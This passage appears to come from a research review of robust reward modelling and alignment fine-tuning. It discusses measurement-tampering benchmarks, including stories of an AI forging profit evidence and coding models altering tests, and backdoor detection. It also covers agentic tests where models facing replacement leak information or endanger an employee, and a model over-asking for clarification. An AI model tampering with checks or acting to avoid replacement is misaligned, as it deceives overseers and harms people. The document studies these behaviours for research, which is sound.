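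A small test trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the evaluation was close to the training preferences and got worse as the evaluation moved away from them, while both robust versions stayed stable.

They also trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the Kullback–Leibler version with $\tau=0.01$ raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but the score for multistep reasoning over stories fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The gain in mathematics probably overstates the benefit. Ordinary DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model with a lower mathematics score than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, which suggests that the baseline run went badly.

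Robust training also has a weaker error guarantee. The bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ preference pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

Giving more weight to high-loss pairs resembles Just Train Twice and has a similar weakness. A pair may have a high loss because it breaks a spurious correlation or because the rater made a mistake, and both kinds of pair get more weight. *TPO* (2026) combines robustness to changes in the preference labels, the prompts and the group weights. Ordinary DPO can widen the margin between the two answers without limit, and TPO's robustness to label changes prevents this.

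### Equal rewards across inferred groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought invariance into the reinforcement learning stage. Their concern was that a language model quickly earns high rewards on easy prompts and neglects hard ones. Nobody labels the groups. RLHF commonly uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and they added an output layer to it that sorts the model's answers into two groups. This layer trains to make the groups' average rewards as different as possible. The language model trains to earn a high reward overall while keeping the difference small:

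$$\max_\theta\; \bar R(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),R_2(\theta)\big)$$

The method combines environment inference with the variance penalty of V-REx. It also adjusts the standard RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, making it stronger for answers in the high-reward group because the model is more likely to be exploiting errors in the reward model there.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They also built versions of group DRO and Just Train Twice that used the same inferred groups. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those from standard RLHF. The table shows the percentage of wins, then of losses; the rest were ties.

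| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-invariant | 40.4, 25.9 | 29.5, 6.7 | 34.1, 17.7 |
| Group DRO | 31.0, 21.7 | 20.9, 13.6 | 25.9, 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 32.1, 20.1 | 23.4, 10.6 | 27.9, 23.2 |

The group-invariant method won most often on all three tasks, but on harmful prompts it also lost more often than the other two methods. Its margin of wins over losses on those prompts was 14.5 points, not far above the 12.0 of Just Train Twice. Without the adjusted penalty, the margin fell to 6.7 points, so invariance alone does not explain the lead. The variance penalty also had to be weak. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 made the method lose to standard RLHF more often than it won on harmful prompts and summaries.

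Requiring equal rewards is much weaker than requiring a rule that holds everywhere. The same reward model scores both groups, so a language model that flatters equally well on easy and hard prompts satisfies the constraint. A model that behaves well might violate it, because some questions have no answer that raters would like. The experiments show that the method makes RLHF more even and stable, but they do not test whether it separates quality from a feature that merely accompanies it.

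### Pairs that differ in one quality

Another approach is to manufacture the missing examples. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call their method Crome. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, called the oracle, names the qualities that ought to matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. The oracle rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
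3. The program takes two existing answers, places them under an unrelated question, and labels them a tie.
4. It keeps mainly the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains the final reward model on these and the original data.

The third step is there because style and substance are hard to separate by rewriting. A clearer answer is often longer as well, so the pairs from the second step could still teach a preference for length. Under an unrelated question, neither answer is accurate or relevant, but they still differ in length, format and tone. The tie label teaches the reward model to ignore these differences. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

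$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, as in the experiments, a tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table compares the RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, of Crome, ordinary training and RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons between answers to different questions. The last two columns show the change from RRM to Crome on difficult chat examples and on safety.

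| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 69.2 → 65.8 | 73.1 → 84.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 59.7 → 58.7 | 72.4 → 78.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 49.3 → 53.6 | 50.1 → 60.0 |

Crome raised the average score every time, mostly through gains in safety and reasoning, but it did worse on difficult chat with the two larger models. It was also more robust when the test inputs contained paraphrases or irrelevant text. Every version trained with some kind of tied pair did better than one trained only on the changes in quality.

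Crome does not need a list of spurious features, which is an advantage over grouping pairs by length or flattery. It does need a list of the features that matter, which a language model (the oracle) provides. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on those features. If the oracle left out candour, or listed a reassuring tone as a quality, the reward model would learn that mistake from the new pairs. With a weaker oracle, Crome still averaged 85.2 per cent, against 82.5 for RRM, so the method does not depend on one particular language model, though this result gives little information about errors that language models share.

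Bharadwaj and colleagues took the opposite approach and started from known biases. They added pairs in which the answer with more jargon or flattery was marked as worse. Although these examples directly targeted the five features, disagreement with the human majority fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias from a reward model can lead the language model trained against it to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice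 questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the higher confidence and the lower accuracy on open-ended questions.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish three outcomes: the correction worked, the language model moved to another bias, or the correction went too far and lowered the true reward. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the language model trained on the corrected reward writes answers that the set does not contain.

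Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results.

By this standard, the lower disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured on fixed pairs is not enough. The tests of Crome also used the reward model to select the best of several new answers. When Crome and RRM each picked from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45.5 per cent of the time and RRM's 22.0 per cent. A language model judge may share the biases in question, so Crome's consistent gains on mathematics problems, where a program can check the result, are better evidence.

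### Ensembles and their shared errors

The most direct test of whether preference data are underspecified is to train many reward models on the same data and see where they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* with models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For each task and size, they pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models.

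The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points for the largest size. They disagreed much more about new answers. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more and tended to overrate each other's choices. RLHF widened the disagreement because the language model adapted to the reward model it trained on.

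Averaging the scores of several reward models improved results somewhat. On a task of summarising online posts, answers chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's answers in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. An ensemble of five with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3 per cent, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90.0 per cent. HyRe's 100 heads all share one pretrained network, so they are closer to the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, which is the less diverse of the two.

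Averaging did not remove the errors that all the reward models shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RLHF with an ensemble, about 50 per cent of answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task, but became shorter and left out numbers on another that rewarded factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that RLHF can push answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

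The judge can have the same problem. Evaluation with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences showed less exploitation of errors than evaluation with a language model that had never seen those preferences. Taking the lowest score, the most cautious way to combine the scores, was generally no better than averaging. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a broader version of this caution, judging a language model by the worst plausible reward model near the learned one, and uses regret as an alternative.

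Disagreement within an ensemble can at least serve as a warning. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured reward models on the same data and found that their scores varied widely for the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this kind of variation may be harmless, because Bradley–Terry training leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to fix this constant before combining their models.

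Banerjee and colleagues use the variance $v(x,y)$ of the scores to hold the language model back where the reward is uncertain. For an answer with average score $\hat r$, training maximises

$$\hat r(x,y) - v(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Raising the probability of an answer therefore costs more when the reward models disagree about it. They trained GPT-2 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with a standard one, using a larger reward model as the measure of true reward. The share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29 to 5 per cent. The average reward did not change significantly, here or in six other combinations of language model and reward source, so the method makes training safer without making the typical result better.

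The variance penalty can't correct a shared error. If all ten models overrate lists by the same amount, lists add nothing to the variance, so the penalty doesn't discourage the language model from writing more of them. In both ensemble studies, the reward models differed only because of randomness in training. Unlike DivDis and ACE, neither study used a loss that rewards disagreement.

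## Can disagreeing models tell a good outcome from one that only looks good?

Daniels and colleagues trained language models with a loss that rewards disagreement, on a problem that resembles the gap between goodness and rater approval. Checking whether a method has separated those two requires knowing which approved answers are actually bad, and with real raters that is often unclear. Measurement tampering is a smaller version of the problem in which the correct answers are known. An AI system tampers with measurements when it makes its work look good on them without achieving the outcome, for instance when a coding model changes the tests so that its faulty program passes. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that if corrupting the sensors is easier than reaching the goal, a powerful system that chooses actions by their predicted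 results may corrupt the sensors instead.

### The detection task

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets for testing detectors. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, and the examples come in two sets:

- **Trusted:** easy examples on which every measurement matches the outcome.
- **Untrusted:** harder examples with measurements but no known outcome. Some are fake positives, in which all the measurements are positive although the outcome did not happen.

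On the trusted set, "the outcome happened" and "the measurements are positive" are always true or false together. Fake positives, where the measurements are positive but the outcome didn't happen, would distinguish the two hypotheses if anyone could label them.

In the dataset Diamond in a Vault, each example is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond inside, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run code. The measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints its contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so they always pass. The trusted programs use 29 simple templates for actions, none of which can make the measurements misleading. The untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates.

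For Generated Stories, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and reading the transaction records. In some stories the AI forges the evidence instead of earning the money. In others it earns the money by hacking or identity theft, which sounds like tampering but leaves the measurements correct.

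The third dataset contains programs that may pass their tests and still be wrong, and the fourth is an artificial task about properties of a text.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Of the two simple baselines, one trains a model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it learns the outcome. The other trains a model to predict the measurements on both sets, in the hope that it is less confident about the fake positives.

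The best method in later comparisons, a probe for evidence of tampering, works in four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements on both sets.
2. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other.
3. Train a linear classifier on the model's internal features to tell these examples from the trusted ones.
4. Apply the classifier to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive.

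When an attempt fools only two of three measurements, the measurements disagree. The probe works if attempts that fool all three look similar inside the model to those that fool two. In Roger and colleagues' experiments, the probe beat the simple baselines on three datasets, but no method beat them on the dataset of programs with tests, where a mix of passed and failed tests may just mean an ordinary bug rather than an attempt to fool the tests.

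### How ACE and DivDis did

Daniels and colleagues tried ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets, using a model with 350 million parameters for the diamond dataset and one with 1 billion for the story dataset. They treated the trusted set as labelled data and the untrusted set as unlabelled, ignoring its measurements. About 10 per cent of the untrusted examples were fake positives. The table shows what the diamond dataset's untrusted training set contains, scaled to 1,000 programs, and the answers that two ideal heads would give.

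| Programs | Measurements | Diamond | Measurement head | Outcome head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | All positive | Present | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | All positive | Gone | Yes | No |
| 350 | All negative | Almost always gone | No | No |
| 150 | Mixed | Almost always gone | No | No |

The probe for evidence of tampering scored highest on both datasets, averaging 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories over eight random seeds. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. It was further behind on the stories but beat the simple baselines there by a wide margin. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

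The table suggests why DivDis was at a disadvantage. Its loss is lowest when the heads' answers are independent, which for these proportions means disagreeing on 500 programs. The ideal heads disagree on only 100, and their mutual information is 0.42 instead of zero. They can't be independent, because the measurement head answers "yes" for every program where the outcome head does.

ACE benefited from a minimum disagreement rate of 0.1, about the true share of fake positives, which a developer would not normally know. If fakes were much rarer, the ideal pair would no longer have the lowest loss. The probe has no such setting, and Roger and colleagues found that it stayed accurate at every proportion they tried.

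Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Roger and colleagues reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe. Daniels and colleagues suspect the difference comes from random variation in training the model that predicts the measurements, and warn against direct comparison.

The result is still encouraging for ACE because it used less information than the probe, which needs several measurements and failed attempts that leave traces. A critical comment on the LessWrong forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that robust and redundant measurements can't be constructed for most important tasks. ACE needs only one measurement that is reliable on the trusted set. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore help against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt.

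### Choosing a head without labels

In the cow and camel task, nothing in the data shows which head classifies by the animal. The tampering task differs because the measurements are positive whenever the diamond is in the vault, so the two rules can disagree only when the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. When the heads disagree, the measurement head should therefore answer "yes" and the outcome head, which follows the stricter, intended rule, should answer "no".

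Daniels and colleagues built this into training. ACE normally selects two sets of unlabelled examples, one for each way the heads can disagree. Daniels and colleagues kept only the set on which the first head answers "no" and the second "yes", so the first head is the outcome head by design and nobody has to label anything.

This saves little work, since one well-chosen label could also settle the choice between two ideal heads. It is useful mainly because that label may be impossible to get. Roger and colleagues define the untrusted set as data that people don't understand well enough to label.

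The rule has exceptions. Roger and colleagues write that a true outcome "almost always" gives positive measurements, and some of their stories include outsiders who try to make a successful AI look like a failure. The score leaves out any mistakes on such cases because it covers only examples with positive measurements.

A more serious problem is that many wrong rules are also stricter than the measurements. One head could output "yes" only if the measurements are positive and the program uses familiar actions. This rule fits the trusted set and outputs "no" wherever it disagrees with the measurement head, but it rejects real positives that involve unfamiliar actions. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The whole untrusted set is harder than the trusted one, so the heads may learn to disagree based on how hard an example is.

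The diamond test set also leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. Roger and colleagues excluded these programs so that detectors of diamonds and detectors of tampering could both score well. The difference between the two kinds of detector matters for a language model, because an answer can be both flattering and correct.

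### Does approval work the same way?

Some training signals have this one-sided structure. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes rewards that check only the final answer, while the true reward also requires complete and sound reasoning. If the answer key is right, every solution that earns the true reward also passes the check. Unit tests are similar if every correct program passes them.

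Rater approval only partly has the structure, because raters also reject good answers. They may dislike an unwelcome correction or fail to follow an unfamiliar proof. Suppose raters approve 80 bad answers and reject 20 good ones out of 1,000. A head that answers "no" at every disagreement would be right about the 80 bad answers and wrong about the 20 good ones.

One-sided ACE might still put the heads in the right order. If the first head learns goodness and the second learns approval, they produce 80 disagreements of the required kind, with "no" from the first and "yes" from the second. In the reverse order they produce only 20. With a minimum of 5 per cent, or 50 answers, only the right order can reach zero loss. But if raters approved 50 bad answers and rejected 50 good ones, both orders would fit equally well, and the developers would need a label to choose between them. The developers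 would therefore need to know that their raters are too generous more often than too harsh, and roughly by how much.

Counting an answer as approved if any of five raters likes it would also make approval more one-sided. If each rater independently rejected 20 per cent of the good answers, all five would reject only about 3 in 10,000 of them. However, more bad answers would be approved too.

Raters often make the same mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), annotators labelled examples for a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate on the test set. Pooling such labels would not correct the errors, and the labels would contain no contradictions for a probe to learn from.

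Roger and colleagues defend scoring only the positive measurements. They argue that a low reward for correct code that looks wrong just encourages code that works and also looks right. This seems reasonable for code, but I don't think it applies to advice. If raters mark down an unwelcome truth, the model may learn to leave it out, which is one way advice can win approval without being good.

### Larger models and other tests

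The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers designed the tampering themselves. Roger and colleagues also point out that their datasets are fixed, so nothing in them was optimised to evade a detector. Training a model to avoid detection would be a harder test.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested related methods on other data, using models' internal features to flag suspicious training signals. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

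*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a small set of trusted examples without reading internal features. The method slightly changes the model's weights many times, each time measuring the loss on a new input and on the trusted examples. If the losses don't rise and fall together, the new answer probably comes from a different mechanism than the trusted ones. In language models, this detected several kinds of backdoor (planted behaviour that a trigger sets off) with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, which helps keep its mechanism separate, but a model's mechanisms for goodness and approval might overlap far more.

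The results most relevant to approval come from *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested ways of getting true answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using either no labels or labels from easier tasks. In one test, a model had to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent inside the model, whether or not that feature is truth.

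The same pattern appeared with political statements. Even when the prompt was about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many directions in the model's internal features.

Rare failures were also hard to detect. In the hardest settings of a test with safe and malicious computer commands, at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe. No method that used these examples scored above 0.75 AUROC. A classifier trained only on easy comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

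Canavan and colleagues found that combining many classifiers helped only partly, whether they weighted each classifier by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy task. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the true labels. But they did not train the classifiers to disagree, so the experiments don't show whether a loss like ACE's would find the truth when a more prominent feature competes with it.

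## What decides the motivation a language model takes from ambiguous fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning examples that fit two motivations do not determine which one a language model will act on. Experimenters can find out by testing the trained model on a case where the two lead to different choices. Several teams have done this while varying what the model read before fine-tuning, a small share of the fine-tuning examples, the instructions that came with the examples, or the training algorithm.

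### Documents that explain the examples

A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the behaviour then proceeds as usual.

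The simplest example from Li and colleagues uses chats in which the assistant states tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers gave one copy of Llama 3.1 8B documents that explained the tastes by affordability, and gave another copy documents that explained them by love of America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats. In tests unrelated to cheese, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

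Documents praising American things might have this effect without any cheese chats. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone did less than documents and chats together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, applied a stricter test to six models. Let $T_{dc}$ be the share of answers that express the value, where $d$ is 1 if the model read the documents and $c$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese chats. The documents change what a model learns from the chats only if they make more difference with the chats than without them:

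$$T_{11}-T_{01} \;>\; T_{10}-T_{00}$$

Across six models and two values, the left side was clearly larger in six of the twelve comparisons and marginally larger in a seventh. The biggest differences were 0.20 for affordability in Mistral Nemo and 0.16 for America in Llama, but Nemo showed no clear effect for America and Llama showed none for affordability. In three models, the pro-American documents worked better without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the method and ran each condition only once, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. Still, the documents' direct effect on the models' opinions was easier to reproduce than their effect on what the models learned from the chats.

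### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations were ordinary single-turn conversations, with no emails or tools.

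Training on documents and then on demonstrations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3 32B. Without the documents, demonstrations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Given enough demonstrations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3's rate came close to zero with or without the documents.

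Qwen2.5's behaviour also depended on whether the spec explained its rules. After training on a spec of bare rules, the model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the original rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

### Charter and Coin

Real values such as affordability come with associations from pretraining. Baines and colleagues therefore invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The dispatcher can follow either of two rules:

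- **Charter.** A crew qualifies if it has the skill and any speciality that the run requires and has done fewer than three runs that week. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank.
- **Coin.** The run goes to the crew with the lowest total price, which maximises profit because the payment for the run is fixed.

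The Charter never mentions price, so a program can set the prices to make the two rules agree or conflict. The experiment had four steps:

1. Midtrain a base model on memos, blog posts and other documents about dispatchers that follow one of the rules, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A control model reads only ordinary text.
2. Train the model to follow instructions in general.
3. Fine-tune it on 8,192 dispatch problems in which both rules pick the same crew. The answers name the crew and give no reason.
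4. Test it on problems in which the rules pick different crews.

The largest base model was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the model given documents about the Charter chose the Charter's crew in 90 per cent of the test problems, and the one given documents about Coin chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent. The control chose the Charter's crew in 37 per cent and the cheapest in 55 per cent. The documents had a weaker effect on Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and no effect on one with 4 billion.

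### Two per cent of the examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with problems in which the rules conflict and the answer follows the rule the documents had not taught. Charter choices fell from 90 to 13 per cent in the Charter model, and Coin choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent in the Coin model.

The paper describes both changes as reversals, but its full results show that the second was only partial. After 164 Charter examples, the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew, by 46 per cent to 38. The same examples reduced Coin choices to 9 per cent in the control, so the Coin documents still made a difference of 37 points. The Charter documents made a difference of only 8 points once the 164 examples favoured Coin. In the two Gemma models, the preference reversed fully in both directions. More midtraining did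 little to prevent the reversal in GLM, where raising the Charter dose to a billion tokens left Charter choices at 17 per cent.

The table shows the percentage of Charter choices in the test for each Gemma model at its largest dose of documents and for GLM at 190 million tokens. Every model also trained on the ambiguous examples.

| Added to the ambiguous examples | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
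|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 43 | 37 |
| Charter documents | 65 | 75 | 90 |
| 164 Charter examples | 65 | 85 | 77 |
| Charter documents and 164 Charter examples | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Charter documents and 164 Coin examples | 9 | 5 | 13 |

The third row is encouraging for a developer who knows the intended rule, because the 164 disambiguating examples did about as much as tens of millions of tokens of documents, and the two worked well together. The last row shows that wrong answers on 2 per cent of a dataset can undo everything the documents achieved if those are the only examples on which the two motivations differ. Careless raters or a faulty test could introduce such errors.

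The compression model of Marty and colleagues offers one possible explanation. Documents about the Charter shorten the description of that rule, which is enough to favour it as long as both rules predict every answer. Each conflicting example then adds to the description length under the rule it contradicts, and 164 of these additions can exceed the one-time reduction from the documents. The small networks of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, kept to a simple feature although 5 per cent of their examples contradicted it, possibly because their complex features were hard to learn, whereas both dispatch rules are fairly easy for a large pretrained model.

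Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, the Charter models kept choosing the Charter's crew as the gap grew. After the 164 Coin examples, they chose it far less often as the gap grew, as if they were weighing the Charter against the price rather than simply swapping one rule for the other.

A developer questioning the models would have seen almost no sign of the change. The model that followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time and the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time scored about the same on a quiz about its clauses. They recited its criteria equally readily when asked how they would choose a crew, and expressed similar support for putting rules before profit.

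The documents gave more protection in the email test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the good demonstrations with bad ones, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents, and reached 65 per cent without them. At 20 per cent bad demonstrations, the rate with the documents was back at the original 67 per cent. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent were bad. The remaining demonstrations showed the intended behaviour, so they were not ambiguous and worked against the bad ones.

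### Rules that no demonstration covers

Fine-tuning data can also leave open how much of a rulebook a model should follow. Seven clauses of the Charter can decide between crews, but Baines and colleagues built fine-tuning examples in which only five of them mattered. The clauses on the weekly limit and deferrals never affected the answer. A model could therefore answer every example correctly by following either the whole Charter or just the other five clauses. This time, the correct answer in every example was the crew the Charter favoured rather than the cheapest one.

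All the models learned the five clauses, with or without documents about the Charter. On problems that depended on the other two clauses, the documents raised correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM and from 26 to 37 per cent in the larger Gemma. Part of this gain came from worked examples in the documents, because it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples for those two clauses with general descriptions. Worked examples also affected the choice between Charter and Coin. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, documents with worked examples raised Charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent, while documents without them raised Charter choices to only 37 per cent.

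The result was more discouraging in a second invented setting, where fine-tuning on some of the rules in the documents weakened the models' use of the others. The documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four rules and left out four others. After 1,024 examples, GLM's use of the demonstrated rules had risen from 76 to 91 per cent, but its use of the omitted rules had fallen from 75 to 50 per cent. In the smallest model, use of the omitted rules fell from 48 to 9 per cent.

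### Reinforcement learning in place of demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also replaced the dispatch demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which both rules earn full reward on the ambiguous problems. They used a version of Gemma 4 that can write out its reasoning, which they made by midtraining the base model and adding the resulting weight changes to the public chat model.

Without written reasoning, the Charter model ended up only 8 points more likely than the control to follow the Charter, and both preferred the cheapest crew. With reasoning, the documents made a moderate difference before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow the list of crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest one. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten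 some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Evidence from the laboratories

Baines and colleagues based their methods on public descriptions and expect the leading laboratories to have more effective ones. They also tested few model families and mostly ran each condition once. Two laboratories have published their own tests, with mixed results.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on documents about well-behaved AI systems improves a model's behaviour, and that the effect lasts through later fine-tuning. OpenAI started from these findings in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the aligned action, and a second copy on documents about systems that choose the misaligned action. A third copy trained on neither. All three then received reasoning training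 but no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, both sets of documents gave similar results, equal to or better than no documents. When the models were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The similar results in conversations suggest that the documents helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, and not because the AI systems in them behaved well. Unlike in Li and colleagues' experiment, no demonstrations of the desired behaviour followed the documents.

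The method worked better on Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote a list of desirable traits, midtrained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and fine-tuned it on chats that showed them. The four alignment tests included a simulated patient who tries to get the model to endorse delusions and an auditor who adapts its pressure over five turns. Fine-tuning helped in all four tests, and midtraining helped in most, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning. But the team spent many weeks without a positive result, and early versions often lost general abilities. The models could also list the desired traits before they showed them reliably in conversation, a gap between words and behaviour that also appeared in the dispatch experiment.

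This kind of ambiguity is ordinary, and it caused one of the team's early mistakes. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every training example showed it doing so appropriately, but the examples also fit the simpler rule of always asking. The model learned to ask every time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". More generally, the team found that mixing in normal chats helped prevent side effects of this kind of training.

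### Inoculation prompting

Another way to steer the result is to add an instruction to the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model later answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. To keep only the capitals, the researchers put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, left the answers unchanged, and removed the sentence for the test. The model then replied in English, still often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

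Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. If the model would normally reply in Spanish with a probability of 1 per cent, the loss on a Spanish reply is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, and training can lower it by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 99 per cent, the loss is only about 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to learn about Spanish. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them.

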